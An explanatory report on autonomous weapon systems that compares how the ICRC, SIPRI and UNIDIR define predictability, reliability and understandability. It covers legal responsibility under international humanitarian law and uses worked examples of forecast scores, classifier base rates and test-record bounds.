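# Predictability, Reliability and Understandability of Weapon Systems

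## Autonomous weapons and what their users cannot know in advance

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and participants often ask that the weapons be "predictable, reliable and understandable". These are three different qualities, though people tend to speak of them as one. Which of them an autonomous weapon has matters a good deal, because the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, whereas the user of an ordinary weapon normally does.

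Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that states have never agreed on a definition. They wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control. The definition above follows that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation that protects victims of armed conflict and promotes the law of war. Many governments use a similar one. It depends on only two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. It therefore excludes a drone that flies itself to a point on the map, a missile that locks on to a target someone picked beforehand, and software that recommends targets to an officer.

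A landmine counts as an autonomous weapon because whatever treads on it sets it off after the person who laid it has left. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in this sense without using artificial intelligence.

### From activation to strike

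Long before a battle, developers write a target profile, which is a general description of a type of target in terms that sensors can measure, such as the shape, infrared signature, or speed and direction of a class of military vehicle. A commander later decides where and when to use the weapon, and an operator activates it. The sensors then measure heat, movement, sound or radio emissions, the software compares the readings with the profile, and a match triggers the strike. A person may be watching and may be able to stop the attack, but the weapon does not need that person's input to carry it out.

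Some loitering weapons, a cross between a missile and a drone, circle over an area and dive on any radar whose signal matches a stored signature. A crew that launches one over a stretch of coast for two hours knows the area, the duration and the signature, but not which radar, if any, the weapon will attack or who will be standing next to it at the time. A crew that fires an ordinary guided missile at a radar may also wait some minutes for the impact, but it has chosen the target.

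The crew's ignorance in this example comes from the weapon's normal operation, in which the surroundings trigger the strike rather than the user. This way of operating is also part of such weapons' military appeal. Bo and colleagues explain that some of them can operate where communications are cut off, and that they allow very fast reactions. A weapon that had to wait for someone to confirm each target would lose much of both advantages.

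### Weapons already in service

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for years, mostly for defence. Air defence systems have autonomous modes for shooting down incoming missiles, rockets, mortar rounds, aircraft and drones. Active protection systems similarly defend a single tank or armoured vehicle. Some loitering weapons search for radars and attack them. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a SIPRI study, not presented as complete, that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, while 50 used automatic recognition only to support a human operator, who decided whether to attack.

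Militaries have restricted how they use these weapons. They have used nearly all of them against objects rather than people, kept most of them fixed in place, switched on the autonomous modes for limited periods, and used them at sea or around bases, where few civilians are likely to be. An operator supervises almost every system in real time and can call off an attack. Under these conditions, it may do little harm that users cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit. A ship's crew, for example, has little need to know which missile its gun will shoot down next, as long as only missiles approach the ship in that way. Mines are the exception to this restraint, and most states eventually banned the anti-personnel kind.

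These restrictions are habits, though, and can change. The ICRC is worried about trends towards artificial intelligence in targeting, swarms, a wider range of targets, and "offensive" weapons that search for targets. In 2019 it reported that no autonomous weapon then in use attacked people directly without human authorisation; border "sentry" guns could pick out a person but needed someone's approval to fire. Its more recent paper still says that these weapons are used against objects, and it urges a ban on anti-personnel systems before anyone develops them. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC warned in a joint statement that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

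### Written rules and learned behaviour

As of the ICRC's 2019 survey, most autonomous weapons ran on simple rule-based software. A programmer writes "if x happens, do y" instructions and fixes them at the design stage. One might tell the weapon to fire if an object approaches the ship above a certain speed and on a certain course. An engineer can read the instructions and work out which sensor readings will lead to a shot, but not which readings the sensors will receive in use or what will surround the target at that moment. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC study, makes this point about even the simplest systems. A house full of enemy soldiers is a lawful target, but it may stop being one soon after they move out.

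With machine learning, developers no longer have to write many of the rules a system follows. They feed a network a large number of examples, such as pictures with and without a tank in them, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers are right often enough. No one specifies what a tank looks like, and no one can easily tell from the numbers how the network recognizes one. The ICRC found that with many learning systems it is difficult, and often impossible, for the user to know how the system arrives at its output, which is known as the "black box" problem. Image recognition systems also make errors no human would make, so a user cannot predict their failures by imagining where a tired soldier would fail. Users of learned software may therefore be uncertain about the software itself, in addition to the uncertainty about the world that users of rule-based software face.

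The predictability of a weapon that uses machine learning depends partly on when the learning takes place. In offline learning, developers train the system only before deployment. In online learning, the system keeps adjusting to what its sensors pick up in the field, so the weapon used in an attack may differ from the one that testers examined. Bo and colleagues report that some states have said they would never deploy weapons that learn online. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose functioning can change in this way after activation would likely be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it illegal in all circumstances. A network that has stopped learning may be just as hard to interpret, but it does not change between testing and use, and arguments about "AI weapons" are mistaken when they ignore this difference.

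### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
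- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep incidental harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Each duty requires a judgement about particular things in a particular place, which the user of an autonomous weapon has trouble making. On the ICRC's reading, the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Some lawyers date the attack from the moment the weapon detects or selects a target. Even on that view, unless a supervisor is watching, no human takes part at that moment, so any human judgement about the strike has to come earlier.

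How hard it is for users to judge a weapon's effects in advance depends heavily on the target. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built to respond to the signature of a type of military submarine, but civilians fleeing in utility trucks could trigger a weapon meant for trucks of the same shape that enemy soldiers have taken over. One remedy is to tighten the parameters of use, which are the limits a user sets on target types, area, duration and number of attacks, so that the user has fewer possible outcomes to judge. Boulanin and colleagues found that experts disagreed over whether better technology could one day overcome the legal difficulties, but agreed that users need control over these parameters, the environment, and how people supervise the machine.

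### Who answers for a strike, and in what sense

"Responsibility" can mean the duties a person has before acting, or the blame and penalties that may follow afterwards. Bo and colleagues observe that diplomats have spent most of their time on the duties. Less attention has gone to what happens after an autonomous weapon has hit the wrong people, when "responsibility" can mean several things, each with different conditions.

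Moral responsibility is the broadest kind. A person bears it when others can fairly blame them for what they did, whether or not any court could try the case. Many people think blame is fair only if the person had some control over the outcome and some ability to foresee it. On this view, if nobody involved in a strike could have prevented or foreseen a harm, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no human can fairly be held responsible for that harm. Whether such gaps really arise is one of the main points in dispute.

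Individuals can be held criminally responsible for war crimes, which are serious violations of IHL, only if a court finds both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires that the accused attacked civilians intentionally. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions uses the word "wilfully". Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning conscious risk-taking, is enough. Negligence is not enough under either treaty, though it is under some national laws. Bo and colleagues conclude that a court cannot convict a person for weapon behaviour that was unforeseeable, but it remains hard to determine which accidents testing and training should have revealed.

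Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, it can apply to a military commander who should have known of the crimes but did not. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly, although some lawyers see it as a ready-made solution. It assumes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot form the intent that would make its behaviour criminal. A commander can still be liable for a human operator who misuses the weapon, but that again depends on the operator's own state of mind.

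A state is responsible for any act or omission that breaches its international obligations and is attributable to it under international law, usually because its armed forces or other agents were involved. The general rules do not require any agent to have been at fault, although a particular obligation may. A state may therefore have to answer for a strike even though no soldier is guilty of a crime. The rules also cover the weapon's development, so a state that skips a required legal review has already committed a breach. However, lawyers have not settled when an unintended strike counts as a breach.

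In 2019, states agreed in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that humans must retain responsibility for the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The CCW is the main forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. Transcend (2026) reported that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched a compendium in July 2026 that examines compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL) in realistic combat scenarios.

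Progress in the CCW is slow because its 128 states parties decide by consensus. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations in November 2026. An expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The ICRC (2026) publicly regretted the outcome.

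Any text the drafters produce will have to address what users know about their weapons. A commander who cannot predict whom a weapon will strike may still know that it picks the right kind of target nineteen times in twenty. Another may foresee fairly well what it will do in a particular place and time, and a third may understand how its sensors distinguish a tank from a tractor. A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Which property of a weapon, or of its user's knowledge, does responsibility for an attack depend on?

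## How the Red Cross, SIPRI and UNIDIR define the properties

People have not always meant the same things by "reliable", "predictable" and "understandable", so any answer depends on how these words are defined. In September 2020, seven years into the UN discussions, UNIDIR published a study of predictability and understandability in military AI. In its press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what the two words mean when people apply them to an intelligent system. The short summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists a common taxonomy as the study's first recommendation.

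The ICRC had proposed its own definitions a year earlier, and it developed them with SIPRI in 2020. The three sets of definitions overlap a good deal, but a weapon that is predictable under one can be unpredictable under another.

### Reliability and two senses of predictability

In a March statement to the CCW's expert group, the ICRC (2019) defined predictability as "knowledge of the consequences of use" and reliability as "likelihood of failure". The ICRC's longer paper of August 2019 keeps this distinction and divides predictability in two.

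In its longer paper, the ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, without malfunctions or unintended effects. This is in effect a measure of how often the system fails. A torpedo that fails to explode one time in twenty is less reliable than one that fails one time in a hundred. Reliability is a concern with every complex machine, but the ICRC regards predictability as a particular problem with autonomous ones.

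Predictability in the broad sense is knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in particular circumstances, while in the narrow sense it is knowing how the weapon functions and carries out its task. The ICRC treats narrow predictability as a component of the broad kind, which makes sense because to foresee what a weapon will do to a village, its user has to know both how the weapon responds to things and what it will encounter there.

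The ICRC points out that a system can perform its function reliably but have unpredictable effects, and that a system with predictable functioning and effects can still fail often. For example, an old radio that cuts out whenever it rains is unreliable but predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary for discussions of trust in autonomous systems, also separates predictability from reliability because "failing could be predictable". In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) measure predictability by how well someone can say in advance what a system will do. They include incorrect outcomes as well as correct ones, so calling a weapon predictable does not mean that it works well.

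In the ICRC's view, a weapon system's predictability and reliability depend on the environment, how the system interacts with it and how complex the task is, as well as on the hardware. Engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft autopilot predictable and reliable than a self-driving car, partly because there are fewer objects in the sky than on a street. A claim that a weapon is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment and the task.

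### The mine and the loitering weapon

The ICRC illustrates its scheme with two weapons. One is the anti-personnel mine.

A mine can be highly reliable because it detonates whenever a certain weight presses on it. It can also be highly predictable in the narrow sense, because anyone who knows the trigger weight knows what will set it off. In the broad sense it is highly unpredictable, because nobody knows who or what will step on it, or when. The victim may be a soldier next week or a farmer's child in ten years. The ICRC attributes the indiscriminate effects of anti-personnel mines to this broad unpredictability, and says those effects led to the 1997 convention that banned the mines.

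Better engineering would not have helped. A more dependable fuse makes a mine more reliable, but the only difference for the people who walk over it is that fewer escape the explosion. Software is not to blame either, because a simple pressure mine has none. The example shows that a weapon can be simple enough to explain on a single page and still leave its user ignorant of nearly everything that matters about its effects.

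The ICRC's other example is a loitering weapon that targets radars. If it always detects the right radar signature, flies to the source and detonates, it is very reliable. If it attacks only when it detects that type of signature, it is also highly predictable in the narrow sense. But its user cannot tell which radar it will hit or who will be nearby, so the ICRC calls it highly unpredictable in the broad sense, like the mine.

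The usual real-world example is the Israeli Harpy, designed to attack air defences. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, note that the Harpy is often described as an autonomous weapon, but that it is unclear whether any military has fielded it in an autonomous mode. The example holds either way, because the user's ignorance follows from how such a weapon selects targets. Their survey of 24 loitering munitions suggests that the concern extends beyond the Harpy. They conclude that sensor-based targeting on certain mobile weapons, with growing range and endurance, appears to have made it less predictable "where, when, and against whom force is used".

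Both weapons are labelled "highly unpredictable", but their users know very different amounts about what they will strike. The person who launches the loitering weapon knows that it will strike a certain type of radar within the hours that its fuel lasts, while the person who lays a mine knows only that something heavy enough will set it off. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC treats broad predictability as a matter of degree, which users can raise by tightening the parameters of use. "Highly unpredictable" is therefore best read as covering a wide range of unpredictability.

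### Unpredictability from the surroundings

In the 2020 SIPRI and ICRC study, Boulanin and colleagues write that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its strike, whatever software it runs on. This is a reason to doubt that better, less opaque software will make such weapons predictable.

They sort the resulting legal difficulties into three "challenges". The numbers challenge is that the law requires value judgements, such as whether civilian harm is excessive, while a weapon operates on technical indicators. The context challenge is that facts change between programming and activation, and again between activation and the strike. The predictability challenge is that attackers have a duty to limit a weapon's effects, but can do so only if they can reasonably foresee how the weapon will function in the circumstances and what will result.

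This last point gives predictability a purpose, which the ICRC's definitions do not. An attacker needs to foresee a weapon's effects in order to limit them, so the foresight only has to be good enough for that. Boulanin and colleagues set the standard at "reasonable certainty" and propose controls on the weapon's use, surroundings and supervision to help users reach it.

They also describe unpredictability as a kind of distance between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. The distance in time, from activation to the strike, may range from hours to months. The distance in space comes from the user's uncertainty about where in an area the weapon will strike. Both contribute to what the study calls "cognitive distancing", a gap in the user's understanding of what the decision will cause. The gap generally widens with more time and space, though how much depends on the weapon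 and the place.

Machine learning adds the black box problem to the unpredictability that comes from a weapon's surroundings, and either can occur without the other. A mine is unpredictable only because of its surroundings. When a weapon that runs on an opaque network is fired on an empty range at targets its testers have set out, nearly all of its unpredictability comes from the software. Replacing the network with readable rules would reduce that unpredictability, but it would not reduce the unpredictability that a mine's surroundings cause.

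Boulanin and colleagues accept that the "fog of war" makes ordinary weapons unpredictable too, but they call the autonomous case fundamentally different because the user of an ordinary weapon chooses the specific target, time and place. They are right about the target. The difference is less sharp for the target's surroundings, because a cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a chosen building while a bus pulls up outside. Autonomous weapons make this existing problem worse, often much worse.

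In their legal discussion, Boulanin and colleagues report that people have called weapons "unpredictable by design" when the weapons use machine learning to adapt their targeting after activation. In their ethical discussion, they use nearly the same words more broadly, for any AI control software that works as a black box. A network that stopped learning before deployment fits only the broader description. The ICRC's statement of March 2019 has the same ambiguity, which matters more there because the ICRC says that a weapon that is unpredictable by design "would be unlawful by its nature". Depending on the meaning, that judgment covers every opaque weapon or only those that change after activation.

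### UNIDIR's three kinds of predictability

In the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel (2020) starts from the demand that "AI should do what we expect it to do" and do it for intelligible reasons. We can expect several different things of a machine, so he distinguishes three kinds of predictability.

**Technical predictability** is how far a system performs in use as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Reliability is the failure rate itself, while technical predictability is whether a rate measured in one setting holds in another. A weapon with a poor but steady record is therefore technically predictable. If a weapon does well on a desert range and then badly in snow, it is technically unpredictable, and people will have trusted it because of its test results.

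A further UNIDIR study, by Holland Michel (2021), examines why it is hard for a system to perform as well in war as it did in tests. It explains that conflict zones are harsh, changeable and full of adversaries, so developers struggle to collect data that represent them. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of the institute's research, lists the most common problems with data. Data may be incomplete, poor in quality or false, or the data a system receives in use may differ from the data its developers had.

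Enemies will also try to cause such differences. The ICRC cites an experiment in which researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and a self-driving car's image recognition system mistook it for a speed limit sign. An army can assume that its opponent is always trying to fool its weapons, while most people on a city street are not trying to fool self-driving cars. The ICRC notes that testers cannot try every input and do not even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tested.

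**Operational predictability** is how well a user can anticipate a system's individual actions on a given mission. A system can have low operational predictability without ever failing. Spazian and colleagues define autonomy as a system's "freedom and latitude in how it achieves its goals", and the more freedom a user grants, the fewer of the system's actions the user has specified. The ICRC contrasts a robot that receives a destination and computes its own route with one whose programmers fix both. The first robot's user may be certain that it will arrive without knowing which streets it will take.

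The ICRC uses reinforcement learning to illustrate an extreme form of unpredictability. Developers set a goal, and the software arrives at a strategy by trial and error. The ICRC compares the result to a drop of water landing on top of a mountain of unknown shape. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not which way it will run, what will happen along the way or when it will arrive. Few people would care which route a parcel robot took, but an armed robot's route may determine who gets hurt.

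Low operational predictability is thus often much of what a military wants when it buys a machine that can find its own way to a target, rather than a defect. It is harder to remove than a software fault because an engineer who removed all of it would also remove the autonomy.

**Predictability of effects** is how well a user can foresee the effects of using the system in a given place and time. It depends on technical predictability, operational predictability and how well the user knows the place. A crew may correctly predict that its weapon will attack the only radar on a headland, but not know that a family is camping behind the mast. Conversely, the crew of a ship far out at sea may foresee the effects of its defensive gun well enough without knowing which incoming missile the gun will engage first.

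In later work, Holland Michel argues that autonomous systems have failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and calls these failures "known unknowns". A user can know that some failure will occur but cannot know which one or when. Two people can therefore disagree about whether such a failure is "predictable" and both be right, unless they specify the level of detail they mean.

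### Understandability and the person who has to understand

Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp how and why a system behaves as it does. In Holland Michel's scheme, it varies with the person's expertise, workload, interface and experience with the system. An engineer with a week and all the documentation may understand an air defence system very well, while an operator with a few seconds, three alarms and a cluttered screen may understand very little of it. Spazian and colleagues therefore write that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities".

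Philosophers have made a similar observation about opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper on military ethics, builds on a 2016 article in which Jenna Burrell identified "opacity as technical illiteracy". Some systems are understandable in principle but opaque to users who lack the skills to examine them, while others are opaque in principle, even to their developers. An army can overcome the first kind of opacity by training its operators, but not the second.

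The ICRC describes rule-based algorithms as relatively transparent and therefore understandable, "assuming one has access to the source code". Developers have that access, but a soldier at a console generally does not, and might not understand the code anyway. The common assumption that older, rule-based weapons are understandable can therefore hold for their developers but not for the soldiers who use them.

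Explainability is a separate property, a system's capacity to give, or be given, reasons for its outputs. Researchers pursue it mostly because they hope it will help people understand the system, but it may not. It is one possible means to understandability, and its value depends on the person who receives the explanation. An operator who has ten seconds cannot use an explanation that takes a minute to read, and an experienced crew can understand a good deal about a system that offers no explanations.

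People also disagree, often without noticing, about what needs to be understood. In March 2019 the ICRC said that those who plan an attack with an autonomous weapon must understand its "capabilities and limitations in the given circumstances". A commander can know that a sensor mistakes tractors for tanks in fog without knowing why. That knowledge helps the commander predict the system's behaviour but does not explain it. Investigators after an attack need more than a list of known weaknesses because, as Spazian and colleagues explain, they have to find out why the system behaved as it did and why certain effects followed.

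### Where the definitions clash

The ICRC's narrow predictability is the most troublesome term because its definition and examples rely on different kinds of knowledge. The ICRC defines it as knowledge of the process by which a system works, but calls the mine and the loitering weapon predictable in the narrow sense because the user knows what will trigger them. A loitering weapon with a learned network might attack one class of radar in every trial and never attack another, although nobody can say how the network tells them apart. This weapon would be highly predictable in the narrow sense by the standard of the examples, but not by the definition.

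The ICRC also switches between knowledge of behaviour and knowledge of process when it discusses software. It calls rule-based algorithms predictable "in their output for a given input", which concerns behaviour, but it objects to black boxes because nobody knows how they reach their outputs, which concerns process. The difference matters little for a mine, because anyone who knows the trigger weight knows nearly everything about the mechanism. With learned software, people can know how a system behaves without knowing how it works. In Holland Michel's terms, confidence that the imaginary weapon will keep behaving as it did in trials falls under technical predictability, and a grasp of how its network works falls under understandability.

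A smaller flaw in the ICRC's definition of reliability is that it requires a weapon to work without "unintended effects" as well as without malfunctions. Whether a mine that kills a child has failed then depends on what the person who laid it intended. If every unintended death counts against reliability, the mine that the ICRC calls highly reliable is very unreliable. The ICRC's example makes sense only if reliability means that the device does what its designers built it to do.

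"Operational predictability" poses a different problem, because people sometimes use the term for a system's individual actions and sometimes for the effects of using the system. These need separate names because one can be predictable when the other is not. The crew of the radar on the headland could anticipate the weapon's action but not its effects.

Some participants treat understanding and prediction as almost the same requirement. In a podcast by Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, the presenter argues that without a sufficient understanding of a system "we will lose predictability". Richard Moyes, who also speaks for the group, says in the podcast that they do not intend to define the terms technically. The claim is plausible when a weapon enters new conditions and its users can rely only on their understanding of how it works. It is much weaker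 when a weapon has a long record in the same conditions, because people can predict many things they do not understand.

*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, describes transparency as covering explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. This fairly describes how diplomats use the word, but a government that endorses "transparency" in this sense has not yet specified what it wants from a weapon.

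The table compares the three schemes. Its left-hand column gives the meaning each term has in the rest of this report. The definitions of predictability and understandability follow Holland Michel, and the definition of reliability follows the ICRC's but omits the clause about unintended effects.

| Term and meaning | ICRC | Boulanin and colleagues | Holland Michel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability:** how consistently a system works as intended, usually given as a failure rate under stated conditions | Reliability, though the wording also takes in unintended effects | Not one of their three legal challenges | Enters through technical predictability |
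| **Technical predictability:** how far a system performs in use as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data | No separate term; a problem of testing | Part of foreseeing how a weapon will function | Technical predictability |
| **Operational predictability:** how far a user can anticipate a system's individual actions on a given mission | Part of broad predictability (which target, where and when) | Part of the predictability challenge | Operational predictability |
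| **Predictability of effects:** how far a user can foresee what using the system in a given place and time will cause | Broad predictability | Foreseeing the effects in order to limit them | Predictability of effects |
| **Understandability:** how far a particular person can grasp how and why a system behaves as it does | Narrow predictability, where it means knowing the process | Part of cognitive distancing, where the software is a black box | Understandability |

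The table has no separate row for the environment because the environment affects every row. Snow can make a sensor fail more often than its good test record suggests. On a crowded road, a weapon has more objects to respond to, and more people are near each one. An operator who understands the system well enough on a quiet day may lose track of what it is doing when forty objects appear on the screen at once.

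## Why a weapon can have one property and lack the others

Suppose that three models of an image-guided weapon each fail in 2% of uses, meaning they attack something other than the intended type of target. Model A fails whenever, and only when, there is fog over the target area. Its crew can see the fog before launch, and there is fog on 2% of the days when they use the weapon. Model B fails at random, so its crew can't tell beforehand which launches will fail. Model C is the same machine as A, but nobody has told its crew that fog makes it fail.

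Each model fails about twenty times in a thousand launches, so all three are equally reliable. A's crew can identify the failures in advance and cancel those launches, which leaves about 980 launches with no failures. B's crew has to accept the failures or give up the weapon. C's crew is no better off than B's until it learns how to identify the failures in advance. A sentence in the manual would be enough to explain this, whereas B needs better engineering.

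### Scoring the crews' forecasts

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, quantifies this difference. Before each launch, the crew states a probability *f* that the weapon will fail. The outcome *o* is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The Brier score is the mean of (*f* − *o*)² over all launches. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

A's crew forecasts with certainty that the weapon will fail in fog and succeed in clear weather. It is always right, so it scores 0. The best B's crew can do is forecast a 2% chance of failure every time. Its squared error is 0.02² = 0.0004 on the launches that succeed and 0.98² = 0.9604 on those that fail, so its score is 0.98 × 0.0004 + 0.02 × 0.9604 = 0.0196. C's crew, which knows only the overall failure rate, makes the same forecast and gets the same score.

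A score of 0.0196 is close to perfect only because failures are rare. Anyone who knows only the average failure rate *p* can score *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when *p* is small. Compared with that benchmark, A's crew has removed all the uncertainty and the other two crews have removed none.

B's crew puts the chance of a failed launch at 2%, and 2% of launches do fail, so its forecasts are well calibrated. But they lack discrimination, because the crew can't assign higher probabilities of failure to the launches that will go wrong. Calibration helps a ministry decide whether to buy the weapon, but a commander needs discrimination to decide whether to go ahead with a particular launch.

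None of this requires A's crew to know why fog confuses the software. An engineer might know why B fails, perhaps because electrical noise occasionally corrupts its memory, and still be unable to say which launch the noise will cause to fail. B could therefore be the best understood of the three weapons and also the hardest to predict. Understandability has no formula like the Brier score, and measuring it requires questioning the particular people who use the system.

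Now suppose that all three crews move to a coast where there is fog on one day in five.

| | A, crew informed | B | C, crew not informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at the first site | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Crew's Brier score there | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Failure rate on the foggy coast | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Crew's Brier score there | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.1924 |

Unlike A, B is technically predictable, because it performs on the coast just as it did before. A has become ten times less reliable, but its crew still forecasts every failure, so it is operationally predictable, at least for failures, while B is not. C's crew still forecasts 2%, and its score becomes almost ten times worse.

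The best of these three weapons for a crew depends on whether the crew can wait. If it can, the best is A. A crew that has to shoot down an incoming missile in fog gains little from knowing that its weapon is about to fail, unless it has another weapon, and on the foggy coast it might reasonably prefer B.

### Research that separates the properties

Researchers have made similar distinctions for AI in general. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name, imagines six driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but succeed and fail in different conditions. An observer can predict one system's results fairly well from how winding the road is, and another's from how foggy it is. For two more, the observer needs to know both. The results of the last two follow a complicated pattern, if any. The paper argues that, other things being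 equal, the more predictable systems are better, and that developers should put predictability ahead of performance.

The paper also separates prediction from explanation. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, explainable AI is about trying to find out afterwards what led to the failure, whereas predictable AI is about whether anyone could have anticipated it. The robot itself, a separate model or a person with a weather report can make this prediction before the robot sets off.

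The paper's test for liability is whether harm was predictable "by any available and conceivable diligent method", rather than by the system or its designers. By this standard, C's failures are as predictable as A's, because a diligent tester would have noticed the fog, but C's crew cannot predict them. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can predict the weapon's behaviour.

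In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured such properties in real AI agents, which carry out tasks such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. They point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular, foreseeable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, which is the difference between A and B. They use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The ICRC uses the word to mean the failure rate, which is closer to what they call accuracy.

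The score for consistency of outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate when a task is run several times. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If two agents both succeed 60% of the time, one that always succeeds at the same tasks and always fails at the others scores 1, while one with a 60% chance at every task scores 0.04. If each day's conditions count as a task, weapons A and C score 1 and B scores 0.92. C scores as high as A because the formula measures only the machine's behavior, not what the crew knows.

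Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability by asking the agent how confident it is and subtracting the Brier score of its answers from 1, so that higher is better. This would suit a weapon poorly because the agents rate their confidence after finishing the task, when a weapon would already have struck. The measure is also based on the machine's forecasts rather than the user's, and A's crew can forecast perfectly even if its weapon doesn't report its confidence.

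Researchers tested 15 AI models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, running each task five times. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall. Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Because these tasks are very different from combat, we can infer little about any weapon from the results. However, they show that the properties can change separately in real systems as well as in hypothetical ones.

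Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable system would have all these qualities anyway. They agree that a system that never fails is consistent and can correctly claim complete confidence, but reply that current systems are far from that point. Even perfect functioning would not give an autonomous weapon all these qualities, as the example of the mine showed.

### The same classifier in two places

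A weapon's surroundings can change what it hits even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a weapon attacks everything its classifier flags as military, and the classifier flags 95% of the military objects it sees and 2% of the civilian ones.

The first place contains 10,000 objects, half of them military. The weapon attacks 4,750 of the 5,000 military objects and 100 of the 5,000 civilian ones, so about 98% of its attacks (4,750 of 4,850) are on military objects.

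The second place also has 10,000 objects, but only 1% are military. The weapon attacks 95 of the 100 military objects and 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so only about 32% of its attacks (95 of 293) are on military objects.

In general, if *s* is the share of military objects the classifier flags, *f* the share of civilian objects it flags and *p* the share of all objects that are military, then the share of attacks that hit military objects is

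*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With these error rates, half of the attacks hit civilian objects when about 2% of the objects are military. The classifier would have to flag only about 0.02% of civilian objects, a hundredfold improvement, to be right in 98% of its attacks in the second place.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the classifier's overall accuracy in either place, but that figure does not show any of this. The classifier labels 96.5% of objects correctly in the first place and 98% in the second, so it is slightly more accurate where two-thirds of its attacks hit civilian objects.

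A user who knows the mix of objects in the second place can foresee that most of the attacks there will be mistaken. The effects are then quite predictable, at least in total, and the user has a strong reason not to activate the weapon. The error rates alone are not enough to make this prediction, however well the manufacturer has measured them.

*Artificial Intelligence and War*, Kuntz's 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a similar problem. Experienced soldiers label objects they found in villages where guerrillas were active, and developers train an algorithm on those labels. The algorithm then helps guide troops through a village with hardly any guerrillas, where it treats far too many household objects as suspect. In another of Kuntz's examples, an algorithm recognizes Russian tanks extremely well, but it would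 be a disastrous guide to whom to shoot because both armies on the battlefield drive them.

Kuntz proposes letting commanders raise the confidence an algorithm needs before it identifies a target, for instance when schoolchildren are visiting a military base. This would lower *f*, but normally *s* too, so the weapon would miss more military objects. To choose the setting well, commanders have to know about the schoolchildren, and no property of the algorithm can guarantee that they will.

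### What a clean test record establishes

The failure rates used so far were invented, but testers have to estimate a weapon's actual failure rate from a limited number of trials.

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. By the usual 95% standard, testers can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, but they cannot conclude that the rate is zero or even close to zero.

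After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so testers need about 3,000 such trials to lower it to 0.1%. If one trial fails, they need about 470 trials in total, rather than 300, to keep the bound at 1%. Live firings on this scale soon become impractical when the missiles are expensive.

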